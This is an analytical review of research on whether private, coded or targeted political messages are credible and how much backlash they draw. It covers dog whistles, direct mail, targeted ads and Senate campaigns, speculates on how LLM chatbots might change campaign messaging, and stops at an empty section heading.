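In June 1992 Bill Clinton spoke at a conference of Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition and attacked another guest, the recording artist Sister Souljah. After the Los Angeles riots, she had asked why black people should not take a week to kill white people. Clinton compared her words to those of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Jackson was furious, which reassured Democrats who wanted to see Clinton stand up to him. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) uses the episode to argue that a statement can be informative even if making it does the politician no direct harm, because when he shows one group that he agrees with it, he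 also shows another group that he disagrees with it.

In Foster's model, a politician secretly agrees with one of two opposed groups and publicly sides with either one. Each group decides how much help to give him, and he uses that help to change policy. A share t of the help can serve only the group's own goals. Gun-rights activists, for example, won't march for gun control. A politician who agrees with the weaker group could pose as an ally of the stronger one, but he could then use only a share 1 − t of its help for his real goal. He is honest if the weaker group's help is worth at least as much as that usable share.

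So if half of a group's help is useless to an impostor, the weaker group must be at least half as strong as its rival, and if only a fifth is useless, at least four-fifths as strong. If an impostor can use all of it, the groups must be exactly equal, the same narrow condition that applied above to a candidate who cares only about votes. *Credibility and backlash* (Foster 2021) presents a later version of the model and puts money and individual votes in this last category. Making enemies in public is therefore better proof for activists and organizers than for ordinary voters, who receive most campaign texts.

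The 2021 paper applies the model to Donald Trump. Prominent opponents of immigration had distrusted Republican promises since a 1986 law that they thought the government never properly enforced. Trump's attacks on Mexican immigrants cost him support among moderates and minorities, and Foster argues that this helped convince figures such as the columnist Ann Coulter that he meant what he said. They in turn influenced voters. The case fits the model but is limited evidence for it, because Foster concedes that Pat Buchanan and Tom Tancredo had clearly opposed immigration in earlier campaigns, before immigrant groups had gained the strength the model requires.

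*The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) reports two online experiments about an imaginary college election. People who had reason to think the system illegitimate tended to see a candidate who openly lied and broke norms as an authentic champion of their interests. Zuckerman Sivan told MIT Sloan that such listeners understand the falsehood as an attack on the establishment. A candidate can hardly show defiance with a message the establishment never sees, but the experiments did not compare public lies with private ones.

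Foster addresses private messages only in a footnote about dog whistles. The model implies that a private message can't credibly inform anyone unless sending it has some drawback for an impostor. Foster suggests the drawback might be the effort of learning what a group's symbols mean, or the risk that some opponents hear the message anyway. An LLM that already knows the slang and symbols of many groups would remove most of that effort.

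A voter has more reason to believe a written promise if she can pass it to a reporter, because the risk of exposure makes it a little like a public one. The campaign therefore faces a trade-off, because the safer it is from leaks, the less reason she has to believe its promise. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders preferred free messages but began to burn money to make themselves believable when their interests diverged further from the receiver's. Similarly, a campaign that wants a skeptical voter to believe an extreme promise might have to accept some risk of a leak.

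### When a private claim can still persuade

Private, unverifiable claims can sometimes sway even voters who reason perfectly. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) gives an example in which all voters want the same thing, and a candidate is either good or bad for them. They think there is a 40% chance that she is good, and each will vote for her only if that chance exceeds 50%. If she tells everyone that she is good, they learn nothing and she loses.

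The candidate does better by writing to voters separately. If she is good, she tells everyone so, and if she is bad, she tells a randomly chosen bare majority that she is good and admits the truth to the rest. In 100 such elections, a voter would hear that she is good in all 40 where it is true and in about 30 of the 60 where it is false. When he hears it, the chance that it is true is therefore about 40 in 70, or 57%, so he votes for her. She wins every time because a majority always hears that she is good. Titova's conclusion that private cheap talk can't rescue a losing campaign concerns voters with opposing preferences, so the two results are compatible.

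Salcedo's strategy works only if a voter can't tell whether he belongs to the chosen majority. A chatbot that asks about immigration and makes its extreme promise only after hearing an angry answer gives him a good clue that he does. If he realizes that the campaign would have told someone like him the same thing in any case, the promise carries no information.

Reputation can also make private words credible, and Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave it out. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 and concluded that private messages were a more precise channel than public statements, although actions shaped leaders' perceptions more than either. Their findings challenged a view often held by scholars of international relations, that leaders can easily dismiss private threats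 because the sender risks nothing by making them. But governments deal with each other for years and can punish a lie, while a voter who gets a few texts before an election has much less power to do so.

### Recipients who don't ask who else is listening

All these arguments assume that the recipient knows a message is private and thinks about why the sender chose to say it. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what the recipient should conclude when a sender tells her in private what he could have said in public. A suspicious voter might conclude that he is hiding it from people who would object, and might even take that as a sign of sincerity, but many voters will never wonder why he said it in private.

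The argument is also much weaker when a message makes no promise. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, wording matters only through the information it conveys. But a story about a crime by an immigrant can make a reader angry or afraid without persuading her of anything about the candidate's plans. Foster quotes the political psychologist David Sears, who described reactions to political symbols as automatic and emotional, with little weighing of costs and benefits. If that is right, an incendiary message can work on someone who doesn't trust its sender. She may still have to believe that the crime happened, but she can check that, and a true story chosen for its effect would hold up.

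A voter can't reason very well about the motives of a group she doesn't know. A group with no candidates, donors or reputation to lose risks little by making an extreme statement, even in public, so it loses little credibility by making the statement privately. It can also use somebody else's name, as the Musk-backed group did in Wisconsin, and a voter who reasons carefully about the supposed sender's motives will then reach the wrong conclusion.

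Finally, she may think that everyone received the same text. This is a sensible guess about the opening message, but she may not notice when later messages are written only for her. She would then treat an extreme promise as if the candidate had made it publicly, and give him credit for accepting a backlash that he had avoided.

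## Earlier ways to reach one audience without the others: coded language, direct mail and targeted ads

Long before campaigns could hold a separate conversation with each voter, they could hide messages from some of the people who would object. Some used phrases that only part of an audience would understand. Others used mailing lists, and later online targeting, to choose who saw a message. Neither method made messages completely private, but how campaigns behaved with partial privacy is the closest available evidence of what they would do with more.

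In a passage that Saul quotes, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater explained why politicians turned to coded language. He said a politician could use a racial slur openly in 1954, but by 1968 "that hurts you. Backfires. So you say stuff like forced busing". By his account, backlash did much more to change the wording of racial appeals than to stop them.

### How a dog whistle works

Henderson and McCready (2018), in *How dogwhistles work*, call the listeners who catch a dog whistle's second meaning the ingroup and everyone else the outgroup. In a standard example, George W. Bush spoke in his 2003 State of the Union address of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and idealism of the American people. Most listeners heard a routine compliment, but many evangelical Christians recognized a phrase from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood", where the power is Christ's. Saul explains that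 Bush badly needed the votes of fundamentalist Christians but also needed the votes of people whom fundamentalism made nervous.

Saul calls this an overt dog whistle, because the intended listeners know they are getting a message and nobody else does. Bush's repeated condemnation of the 1857 Dred Scott decision, which denied citizenship to black Americans, worked similarly. Opponents of abortion often compare that ruling with *Roe v. Wade*, so they understood that he wanted *Roe* overturned. Other people thought he was only condemning slavery and wondered why he felt the need to.

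A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is the Willie Horton ad, which helped George H. W. Bush against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, in 1988. The ad attacked a program that gave prisoners temporary leave, and it told the story of Horton, a convict who raped a woman and stabbed a man while he was out. It never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that greater exposure to the ad made racially resentful voters more likely to favor Bush. (Racial resentment is a survey measure of beliefs such as the view that black Americans would do as well as white Americans if they tried harder.) That effect began to fade after Jesse Jackson called the ad racist.

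Jackson could criticize the ad because he could see it, and his criticism reached many of the voters who had seen it too. Privacy would have spared the Bush campaign that criticism, but a private message would not have received the free airtime that news coverage gave the ad. The original ad ran only briefly and in a small area, and most people saw it because reporters kept replaying it in stories about crime or negative campaigning. Saul calls this unintentional dog whistling, since the reporters had the same effect on viewers without meaning to.

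Covert dog whistles can work by drawing on attitudes people already hold. In an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley, which Saul describes, a survey asked whether the government should spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programs. For some respondents, the question said "violent inner city criminals" instead. People's racial attitudes were related to their answers only when the question included "inner city". People who held negative stereotypes of black Americans then became more likely to choose prisons, and people who rejected those stereotypes became more likely to oppose them. So the phrase moved some people away from the position a tough-on-crime candidate would want them to take, and he couldn't have kept them from hearing it.

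Even ordinary policy language can have this effect. Saul also reports that Valentino and colleagues tested a mock Bush ad about "wasteful spending". A version with neutral pictures, such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty, still strengthened the link between viewers' racial resentment and their choice of candidate. The link disappeared when the ad showed black families as hard-working and deserving. An LLM that drafts messages about government spending could therefore send dog whistles unintentionally, and a campaign that rewarded it for replies and donations might never learn why some wordings did better.

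### Why a code needs a mixed audience

In *How dogwhistles work* and later lectures, Henderson and McCready sort dog whistles by what the ingroup learns. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, calls "wonder-working power" an identifying dog whistle, because evangelicals mainly learn from it that the speaker is one of them. An enriching dog whistle also adds to the sentence's content. When the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke in 2014 of men not working "in our inner cities", some listeners heard a claim about black neighborhoods in particular.

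The account treats each listener as someone who guesses what kind of person is speaking. McCready calls that kind of person a persona. After hearing some words, the listener updates her guess by Bayes' rule:

P(persona | words) ∝ P(persona) × P(words | persona).

The first term on the right is how likely she thought the persona was beforehand. The second is how often she thinks people with that persona use those words. A code works because listeners estimate the second term differently. An evangelical knows that evangelicals are much more likely than other people to say "wonder-working power", but someone who has never heard the hymn doesn't.

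The speaker then adds up how much each listener likes or dislikes the persona, weighted by how likely that listener now thinks it is that the speaker has it. McCready doesn't give a numerical example, but suppose insiders and outsiders are equally numerous and everyone starts out 50% sure that a candidate has the persona. Insiders think people with the persona are nine times as likely as others to use a certain phrase, so hearing it makes them 90% sure. Being certain that the candidate has the persona would raise an insider's approval by 1 point and lower an outsider's by 2.

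| What the candidate does | Insiders' belief | Outsiders' average belief | Change in approval, compared with neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it openly to everyone | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |
| Uses a code that no outsider recognizes | 90% | 50% | +0.4 |
| Uses a code that half of outsiders recognize | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| Uses a code that all outsiders recognize | 90% | 90% | −0.4 |
| Says it openly to insiders alone | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |

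In this example, a perfect code gives the candidate most of the benefit of perfect privacy. Privacy has a much bigger advantage once outsiders begin to recognize the code, because only the private statement keeps its value.

However, the last row assumes that insiders fully believe what the candidate tells them in private, and Farrell and Gibbons showed that they may have good reason not to. If a private statement leaves them less than 90% sure, the candidate does better with the unrecognized code. McCready notes that dog whistles are deniable but still risky, since the wrong person may detect one. That risk could make a coded signal more believable than a private promise.

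McCready also points out that with only one listener, a dog whistle reduces to ordinary social meaning, and the speaker picks the words that suit that listener best. A chatbot in a private conversation also has only one listener. If that voter is already known to share the candidate's view, the chatbot has no obvious need for coded language.

### A test with a hymn

The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested Bush's phrase on people likely and unlikely to know it. In 2006 she showed participants a video of an invented candidate, Mike Reynolds, giving a short speech about compassion. One version ended with the line about "wonder-working power", another with an openly religious appeal, and a third had no religious content. Beforehand, a caller from Albertson's project had telephoned ten Pentecostal churches on the pretext of a school assignment about hymns. The five that agreed to answer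 all knew "There Is Power in the Blood".

About 400 Pentecostals and nearly 800 people from the general population took part. The main analysis compared Pentecostals who knew the phrase with members of the general sample who didn't. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how likely they would be to vote for Reynolds.

| Version of the speech | Pentecostals | General sample |
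|---|---|---|
| No religious language | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| "Wonder-working power" | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| Openly religious | 3.42 | 3.03 |

The open appeal did roughly as well as the coded one among Pentecostals and clearly worse among everyone else. It did worse mostly among people who thought politicians talked too much about religion. Fewer than 3% of the Pentecostals thought so, and 85% thought politicians talked about it too little.

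The differences are small for a five-point scale, and the one for Pentecostals' votes just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though their first impressions of Reynolds improved significantly. Taken at face value, the open appeal gained 0.15 points among Pentecostals and lost 0.32 among others, so a candidate would need an audience about two-thirds Pentecostal to gain overall. The coded phrase gained 0.24 and lost 0.14, which lowers the threshold to a little over a third. The loss of 0.14 may well be chance, because the general sample seems to have missed the religious meaning. But if even a small part of it is real, a phrase that everyone hears is a poor way to win over a small group. A private message has no such threshold because the rest of the electorate doesn't hear it.

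### Who responds to racial codes

An experiment by the sociologists Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer found that racial codes did not work best on a conservative party's core supporters. According to Brown University (2019), they first measured racial resentment among more than 800 white Americans. About two weeks later, each participant read one of three political statements without learning who had made it. The coded statement, by Ronald Reagan, was about welfare, "inner cities" and absent fathers. The openly racist one, from the American Freedom Party, was about food stamps. The control was a senator's complaint about "global warming alarmists".

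The coded statement had its largest effect on white liberals with high racial resentment, who turned against welfare compared with the control group. The openly racist statement moved them too, but less. Neither statement changed conservatives' views, although they were already more hostile to welfare and had probably heard such arguments many times. Wetts and Willer found a similar pattern among liberals when they replaced welfare with gun control. The two welfare statements also differed in author and tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coding as well as changing two words would.

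Wetts estimated that racially resentful white liberals make up about 3% of the population, or some 10 million people. In data from the American National Election Studies, they were especially likely to switch from Barack Obama in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. They look much more like swing voters than the core supporters in Glaeser and colleagues' model. They are also a problem for the idea that privacy frees senders to be extreme. If Saul and Mendelberg are right, some voters respond to racial cues only as long as they don't notice them, because they would reject open racism themselves. Such voters would reject an openly racist message even if nobody else could see it, so a campaign using a chatbot to win their votes would still have to hint.

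Psychologists have found a related pattern among white Christians, who thought a politician worried about anti-Christian bias was more willing to fight for white people than a control politician was. Both white and black Christians found him less offensive than a politician worried about anti-white bias, but black Christians thought he was unlikely to fight for black people.

An appeal can carry racial hostility without even an indirect reference to race. For *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang ran an online experiment with 935 Americans in August 2016. Each participant read one of three 107-word passages: a bland one about how hard it is for government to hear its citizens, an attack on corrupt politicians and Washington insiders, or an attack on illegal immigrants. Participants then rated their feelings toward various groups from 0 to 100.

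Among Republicans, the attack on politicians lowered the average rating of African Americans from 75.0 to 68.9 and of legal immigrants from 72.1 to 65.5. In the whole sample, it lowered ratings of minorities about as much as the attack on immigrants did. In an early draft, Bonikowski and Zhang also reported a drop in Democrats' ratings of African Americans. Bonikowski's *New publication* (2023), which announces the final article, reports the effect only among Republicans and Trump supporters, and that narrower result is more reliable.

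People who tried to guess the source of the anti-elite passage named both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, so it seems unlikely to cause much backlash. But its effect seems to have depended on years of other speeches. In a second experiment, with 958 people in 2018, an attack on Wall Street and billionaires did not make Democrats colder toward China or other countries that politicians blame for taking American jobs. Bonikowski and Zhang conclude that the first passage worked because right-wing politicians had so often combined attacks on elites with attacks on minorities, while the left had not combined attacks on the rich with attacks on those countries in the same way. If so, a harmless phrase can bring a hostile connection to mind only after someone has made that connection in public.

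### How a code wears out

Coded phrases also work only for a limited time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (Sayeed et al., 2024) describes their rise and decline using two terms from medical testing. A dog whistle is sensitive if most of the ingroup gets the hidden message, and specific if outsiders don't. Senders want both, but as sensitivity rises over time, specificity tends to fall. When a phrase is new, outsiders don't understand it, but neither do most insiders. As it spreads, more insiders learn it, and so do journalists and opponents looking for something to expose.

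The early part of this cycle is visible on Swedish internet forums. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) followed three words on Flashback, a forum with a strong anti-immigrant element, and Familjeliv, which is mostly about family life. One was *återvandring*, or re-migration, which can mean voluntary return to a home country but can also be a polite word for deportation. The others were the Swedish words for "enrich", which people use sarcastically about crimes by immigrants, and "globalist", which can refer to Jews.

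The researchers used a survey in which 900 Swedes replaced each word with a plainer expression to show what it meant to them. They then used a language model to measure, for each quarter from 2010 to 2024, how closely the words' use on each forum resembled the replacements that expressed the hidden meaning. "Globalist" appeared almost twenty times as often on Flashback as on Familjeliv, relative to the amount of text. Shifts toward or away from the hidden meaning on Flashback helped predict later shifts on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. This partly supports the idea that coded words develop among people who already agree and then spread to more moderate places, where more people can use them or object to them. Both forums might instead have been following a third source.

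Coded language can quickly stop working when a slogan invites questions. In 2005 Britain's Conservatives campaigned on "Are you thinking what we're thinking?", supposedly to attract voters who disliked Labour's position on immigration. The press was soon debating what the Conservatives were thinking, which defeated the purpose. People also immediately recognized the code in Donald Trump's remarks about the suburbs. After he told a rally in Midland, Texas, that low-income housing had been "hell for suburbia", the Daily Beast used the headline "Desperate Dog Whistle", as the Columbia Journalism Review recalled, and Merriam-Webster listed "dog whistle" among its words of the week. A code can even become clear enough for a court to punish its use. Oxford University Press (2024) mentions an Austrian policeman who went to prison for using a well-established form of Nazi code.

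A code can still be useful after people recognise it, because the speaker can deny the hidden meaning. Someone who hears "inner city" as a reference to black people can't prove that Ryan meant it that way. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that this deniability reduces some of the risks of manipulative political speech and helps it to spread. The speaker eventually loses deniability too, but the loss may matter less than it once did, since Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, found signs that the norm against open racism had weakened.

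Speakers who intend no coded message may also find that their denials aren't believed. When Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, criticized agencies "tied to big pharma", people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said she thought they worked. McCready uses the case as an example of an identifying dog whistle, but it also shows that speakers have little control over who hears a second meaning.

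LLMs probably shorten the time a coded phrase stays useful. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tested whether GPT-3, an early LLM, could list dog whistles and explain their hidden meanings. Boholm and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which several newer models identified and defined dog whistles with high accuracy. A voter who finds a phrase odd can now ask a chatbot what it means to other people. This makes coded public messages less attractive to senders, while private conversations are becoming cheaper.

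### What coding costs a sender

The most basic drawback of coded language is that it is vague. "Wonder-working power" may convince an evangelical that Bush shares her faith, but she can't learn from it which judges he will appoint. A speaker can use a code to signal whose side he is on, but can't easily use it to make an extreme promise, such as a number of deportations. When AI writes a separate message for each recipient, the sender can be as specific as he likes.

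Coded language also misses some of the people it is meant to reach. When Albertson included the Pentecostals who didn't know the hymn, the effect on their intention to vote for Reynolds was no longer statistically significant. An LLM can avoid this problem by stating the message plainly. It can also pick a phrase the voter has already used in the conversation, which a speechwriter addressing a whole country can't do.

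A private message is less likely to reach someone who objects to it than a coded phrase in a televised speech, but it does more damage if it gets out. Bush could say that he had only praised the American people. A campaign whose chatbot promised mass deportation in plain words could not claim an innocent meaning, although it might blame the software. A cautious campaign could therefore have its chatbot use coded language even in private, which would make the message less clear but easier to explain away.

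Hiding a message from other audiences doesn't remove the recipient's own objections to it. The resentful liberals in Wetts and Willer's study responded less to open racism than to hints, even though they read the statements alone, with nobody there to judge them. A campaign that could reach such voters in complete privacy would have little reason to be more explicit than a politician speaking in public.

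### What campaigns put in the mail

A campaign can say exactly what it means in direct mail, and people who aren't on the mailing list don't see the letter unless someone passes it on.

*The Persuadable Voter* (Hillygus and Shields, 2008) examines how American presidential candidates use wedge issues, which divide a party's usual voters. It found that candidates in 2004 were more likely to raise such issues, including abortion and same-sex marriage, in direct mail than in television advertising. A Republican campaign could send a letter about abortion to Democrats who opposed it without alerting Democrats who supported abortion rights.

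This is some of the best evidence that campaigns become more divisive when fewer people are watching, because the same candidates used both channels in the same election. It also suggests that campaigns do this to win over voters who disagree with their own party on one issue, not only to excite core supporters. But a letter about abortion is not necessarily incendiary, and a candidate may hold the same position in public but prefer not to use television time on it. The finding therefore supports the claim that private channels change which subjects campaigns raise more than the claim that they change how extreme campaigns are on those subjects.

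### Targeted ads and negativity

*Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook and television ads from the 2018 American elections. It compared ads by the same candidate, so the results don't simply reflect the fact that many minor candidates could afford Facebook but not television. The Facebook ads were less negative, less focused on issues, more partisan, and more common early in the campaign than the television ads.

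The lower negativity on Facebook counts against the idea that targeting naturally leads to nastier messages. If campaigns held back mainly for fear of offending bystanders, they should have saved their harshest attacks for Facebook. One likely explanation is that they used Facebook and television for different purposes. Much political advertising on Facebook asks supporters for money, an email address or attendance at an event, which doesn't require attacking anyone. Television reaches more of the undecided voters whom attacks might turn against an opponent.

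The greater partisanship fits the strategic extremism model better, since ads that reach mostly supporters should sound more like those supporters. But the study measured partisan language, which isn't the same as an extreme position.

The conflict with Hillygus and Shields is therefore smaller than it looks, because they asked which issues candidates raised by mail, while Fowler and colleagues asked about tone and partisanship on Facebook. A candidate could send a polite letter about abortion and run a harsh television ad about his opponent's taxes, and both findings would hold. Facebook was also a poor example of a private channel in 2018, because it had opened a public ad archive that May and some campaigns used the platform to reach very broad audiences. Comparing one sender's narrowly and broadly targeted ads on the same platform would better test whether a smaller audience encourages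 harsher language.

### Telling different groups different things

Some senders have told two groups things that were hard to reconcile. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Future Coalition PAC ran ads about Kamala Harris's position on Israel and Gaza. In parts of Michigan with many Muslim and Arab American voters, the ads presented her as a firm friend of Israel and pointed out that her husband, Doug Emhoff, is Jewish. Ads for Jewish voters in Pennsylvania presented her as too sympathetic to the Palestinians, which might have made her more appealing to a Muslim voter who saw them.

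The technology news site 404 Media exposed the details of the targeting using Google's public ad archive, which showed where the group had chosen to run each ad. The ads stated their messages openly instead of in code, so anyone who saw them side by side could tell what each audience was supposed to conclude.

Before Germany's 2021 federal election, the Free Democrats, a free-market party, ran their own Facebook ads with different climate messages for different users. Users interested in environmental topics saw an ad that promised a strict limit on carbon emissions, while frequent travelers saw one that emphasized the party's opposition to bans and restrictions on personal freedom. The satirical television program *ZDF Magazin Royale* uncovered this with Who Targets Me, a group whose browser extension records the political ads that volunteers see and the reasons Facebook gives for showing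 them.

The Free Democrats had a better defense than Future Coalition PAC. A government can cap total emissions and let companies trade permits without banning any flights, so both of the party's ads could have been true. Those ads resemble the true but selective messages in Titova's model. The Harris ads are closer to the cheap talk that Farrell and Gibbons described, except that they made claims about an opponent. The PAC wasn't asking anyone to vote for it, so it had much less to lose than a party would if each audience found out what the other had been told.

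Neither case involved an especially extreme message, so they are better evidence that senders will take advantage of separate audiences to tell them inconsistent things. Outsiders could reconstruct both cases because each ad was a fixed piece of text or video that went to many people. If a chatbot had made the same two arguments in conversation, an investigator would have needed transcripts from both kinds of voter.

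## How much extreme messages cost senders when others heard them

The Free Democrats and Future Coalition PAC each sent different ads to different audiences, presumably because they expected each audience to dislike the other's ads. Researchers struggle to measure how much voters punish senders for such messages, because campaigns tend to drop the ones that would lose them the most support. Some researchers get around this by studying what candidates do when the press is busy with other news. Others show people a message meant for somebody else and ask what they think of the sender.

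### Senate candidates and the newspapers

García-Jimeno and Yildirim (2024), in *Persuasion and Dissuasion in Political Campaigns*, studied 415 US Senate races between 1980 and 2012, using 210,848 newspaper articles and 4,076 polls. They treat a campaign as a daily game between the candidates and the press. Each candidate makes either a statement aimed at core supporters or a moderate one aimed at swing voters. At the same time, each newspaper decides whether to follow the Democrat, the Republican or both. Following a candidate costs money, and only appeals to core supporters make good stories.

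Newspapers want to report the candidate's core appeals, but he wants them to report his moderate statements instead. A core appeal raises turnout among his supporters even if no newspaper reports it, but it drives away swing voters if one does. A moderate statement wins swing voters only if a newspaper reports it. If newspapers always followed him, he would make only moderate statements, and they would no longer have a reason to follow him. Once they stopped, he would go back to core appeals. Either side would lose by being predictable, so both keep varying what they do.

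The table gives the main estimates. Gains and losses are in percentage points of support in the polls.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements aimed at core supporters | 56% | 45% |
| Gain in turnout from one core appeal | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Loss of swing voters if a newspaper reports it | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Gain in swing voters if a newspaper reports a moderate statement | 0.18 | 0.18 |
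| Chance that a given newspaper reports on the candidate on a given day | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The effect of a single statement looks tiny because the model includes a separate statement to every newspaper every day, and an average race had 124 news outlets. If Democrats made 10% more core appeals for a month, raising the share of core appeals from 56% to about 62%, they would gain 3.3 points from higher turnout among core supporters. Republicans would gain 0.8 points from the same relative increase, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The winner's margin in these races was typically around 5 points.

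Those figures leave out swing voters. A Democrat who makes a core appeal gains 0.016 points in turnout, but there is a 1.8% chance that a newspaper reports it. If that happens, he loses 0.69 points and misses the 0.18 points that a moderate statement would have won him, for a total of 0.87 points. At a 1.8% chance, the expected loss is 0.016 points, which is as large as the gain.

García-Jimeno and Yildirim assumed this balance rather than finding it in the polls. They reasoned that a candidate who keeps switching between two kinds of statement must expect to do equally well from both, then worked out how large the swing-voter penalty would have to be for the balance to hold. This is the usual weakness of a structural model, which estimates things nobody can observe by assuming that people behave as the theory predicts. If candidates misjudged the risk, or made core appeals out of conviction,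 the true penalty and the gap between the parties could be quite different.

García-Jimeno and Yildirim used the sports calendar to test more directly whether scrutiny restrains candidates. A close race might change both what candidates say and how much newspapers write, so the researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that affects newspapers' interest in politics but has no other effect on the race. They used games in professional football, baseball and basketball, and in college sport. When a state's fans had more games to follow, fewer newspapers covered its Senate race. The model predicts that candidates will then make more core appeals, and a larger share of the remaining articles did reflect such appeals. This held for both parties and all four kinds of sport, except for Republicans and college games.

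This pattern is consistent with candidates taking more risks when fewer reporters are listening. But an editor with little space for politics might keep only the most partisan stories, which would produce the same pattern without any change in the candidates' behavior.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to incendiary messages. García-Jimeno and Yildirim scored the most common phrases in each race by how closely newspapers associated them with one candidate or the other. They counted an article as a sign of a core appeal if it used enough phrases associated with the candidate it covered. A story about a candidate's plan for steel mills might count as easily as one about a speech attacking immigrants. They also ended their data in 2012 because they wanted a period before social media became a major force in campaigns. Newspapers no longer have the same control over which remarks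 reach swing voters.

Core appeals made up about half of all statements in these races, so backlash didn't stop candidates from making them. Yildirim told Knowledge at Wharton that politicians make these appeals "knowing those messages may also reach voters they were not meant for". But in the model, a candidate whom newspapers could never report on would make only core appeals, because they would raise his turnout without losing him any voters. A campaign would be in the same position if it could rely on its chatbot conversations staying private.

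### When the wrong voters hear a promise

Surveys can measure the penalty directly, though the choices they offer are artificial. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) reports an October 2010 survey that described an invented congressional candidate named Williams to 2,500 Americans. Respondents read that he was either a Democrat or a Republican, and that he had promised to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. They then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

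Williams scored around 50 when he promised to work for the middle class and usually around 30 when he named a narrower group instead. Among people outside that group, naming it lowered his score by 22 to 30 points if he was a Republican and by 18 to 36 if he was a Democrat. People in the group mostly liked him no better than when he promised to work for the middle class.

The exception was a Republican who appealed to religious conservatives. Born-again Christians rated him about 23 points higher than when he appealed to the middle class, while other people rated him about 30 points lower. On these figures, the appeal raises his average rating only if born-again Christians make up more than about 57% of the people who hear it, and they were 32% of the sample. He would lose support overall if he made the appeal on national television. If he mailed it to a list of people three-quarters of whom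 were born-again Christians, his average rating among the recipients would rise by nearly 10 points.

Campaigns' lists often misidentify voters. Hersh estimated that a quarter of the people campaigns target as Latino don't consider themselves Latino, and a voter database listed him as an unmarried Protestant, although he is married and Jewish. In later experiments, non-Latinos who saw a promise to Latinos rated Williams about 25 points lower than those who saw a general promise, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Barack and Mitt, take note*. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) concluded in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* that voters outside the intended group penalize candidates enough to wipe out the gains from targeting. A chatbot that asked each voter about her background before making a promise would avoid many of these targeting mistakes.

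A promise to work hard for unions is far from incendiary, so extreme messages might lose a candidate more support than this one did. But the respondents knew almost nothing else about Williams. In a real race, most voters know more about the candidates, so one unwelcome sentence would probably matter less to them.

The penalty was less consistent when the messages were more realistic. Kang (2024), in *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, showed 1,137 Americans messages from an invented Senate candidate. The messages were based on a real campaign's emails and television ads. Kang found that seeing messages meant for other voters could help the candidate as well as hurt him. One possible reason is that a real fundraising email covers many topics, and an outsider may like some of what it contains, whereas Williams offered only a promise to somebody else.

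### The case that backlash had already faded

Much of the evidence that backlash has weakened is about race. In *The Race Card*, Mendelberg (2001) argued that a racial appeal stops working once white voters recognize it as racial, because they then see that it violates the norm of racial equality. Her main example is the Willie Horton story. For 19 of the campaign's 22 weeks, nobody in public life remarked on the story's racial content. Jesse Jackson did on October 21, and soon afterward George H. W. Bush's ratings began to fall steeply, although he still won. Mendelberg also points to Pat Buchanan, whose appeals were unusually blunt. In a 1996 national poll, 54% of Americans thought he was too extreme.

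In *The "Race Card" Revisited*, the best-known challenge to this theory, Huber and Lapinski (2006) agreed with Mendelberg that people tend to reject openly racist appeals outright. But in two experiments with more than 6,300 people, they found that coded appeals did no more than open ones to bring out racial resentment. Mendelberg replied in *Racial Priming Revived*, citing 17 experiments in which racial cues did affect opinion. She also argued that many of Huber and Lapinski's participants may never have seen the ad meant for them, and that they had answered questions about race just beforehand, which could have hidden the ad's effect.

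Huber and Lapinski found that reactions to open appeals varied with education. In a later article, which The Society Pages quotes, they reported that such appeals did not provoke an egalitarian reaction among less educated people. So part of the electorate may have imposed little or no penalty on senders even before Donald Trump ran for president.

The strongest evidence that the backlash has weakened comes from four nationally representative experiments in Valentino and colleagues' *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* (2018). Racial attitudes had a large effect on people's political judgments whether a message referred to race openly or in code. Many people recognized hostile content but were no longer angry or disturbed by it. If Mendelberg was right that racial appeals failed once people noticed them, this is a serious change, because many people now notice them without rejecting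 them.

Politicians changed their behavior too. Valentino, Newburg and Neuner examined presidential campaigns from 1984 to 2016 and found that the 2016 campaign, which Trump won, had more racial rhetoric and more negative remarks about racial groups than any earlier one.

But the norm did not weaken equally for every group. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) reports two experiments, one before Trump's rise and one after his victory. Open appeals were consistently less effective than coded ones, as Mendelberg had argued, when the messages were about Latinos. That difference sometimes failed to appear for messages about immigrants and never appeared for messages about black Americans.

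Alternatively, the norm may have survived while the people who enforce it lost influence. *The "Racist Card"*, a conference paper from August 2026, argues that conservative leaders rarely attack racial equality itself and instead say that Democrats call people racist to win votes and silence opponents. A voter who believes this can still disapprove of racism while ignoring anyone who points it out. That would weaken backlash just as effectively, because backlash depends on objectors persuading others to object.

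Hopkins and Washington surveyed the same people 13 times between 2008 and 2018. By most of their measures, white Americans expressed less prejudice against black and Hispanic Americans after the 2016 campaign, according to the abstract that Bownds (2019) quotes in *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?*. So if open hostility became more common, it was more likely because people who already felt it had become less afraid to express it than because prejudice had grown.

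### What an election changes

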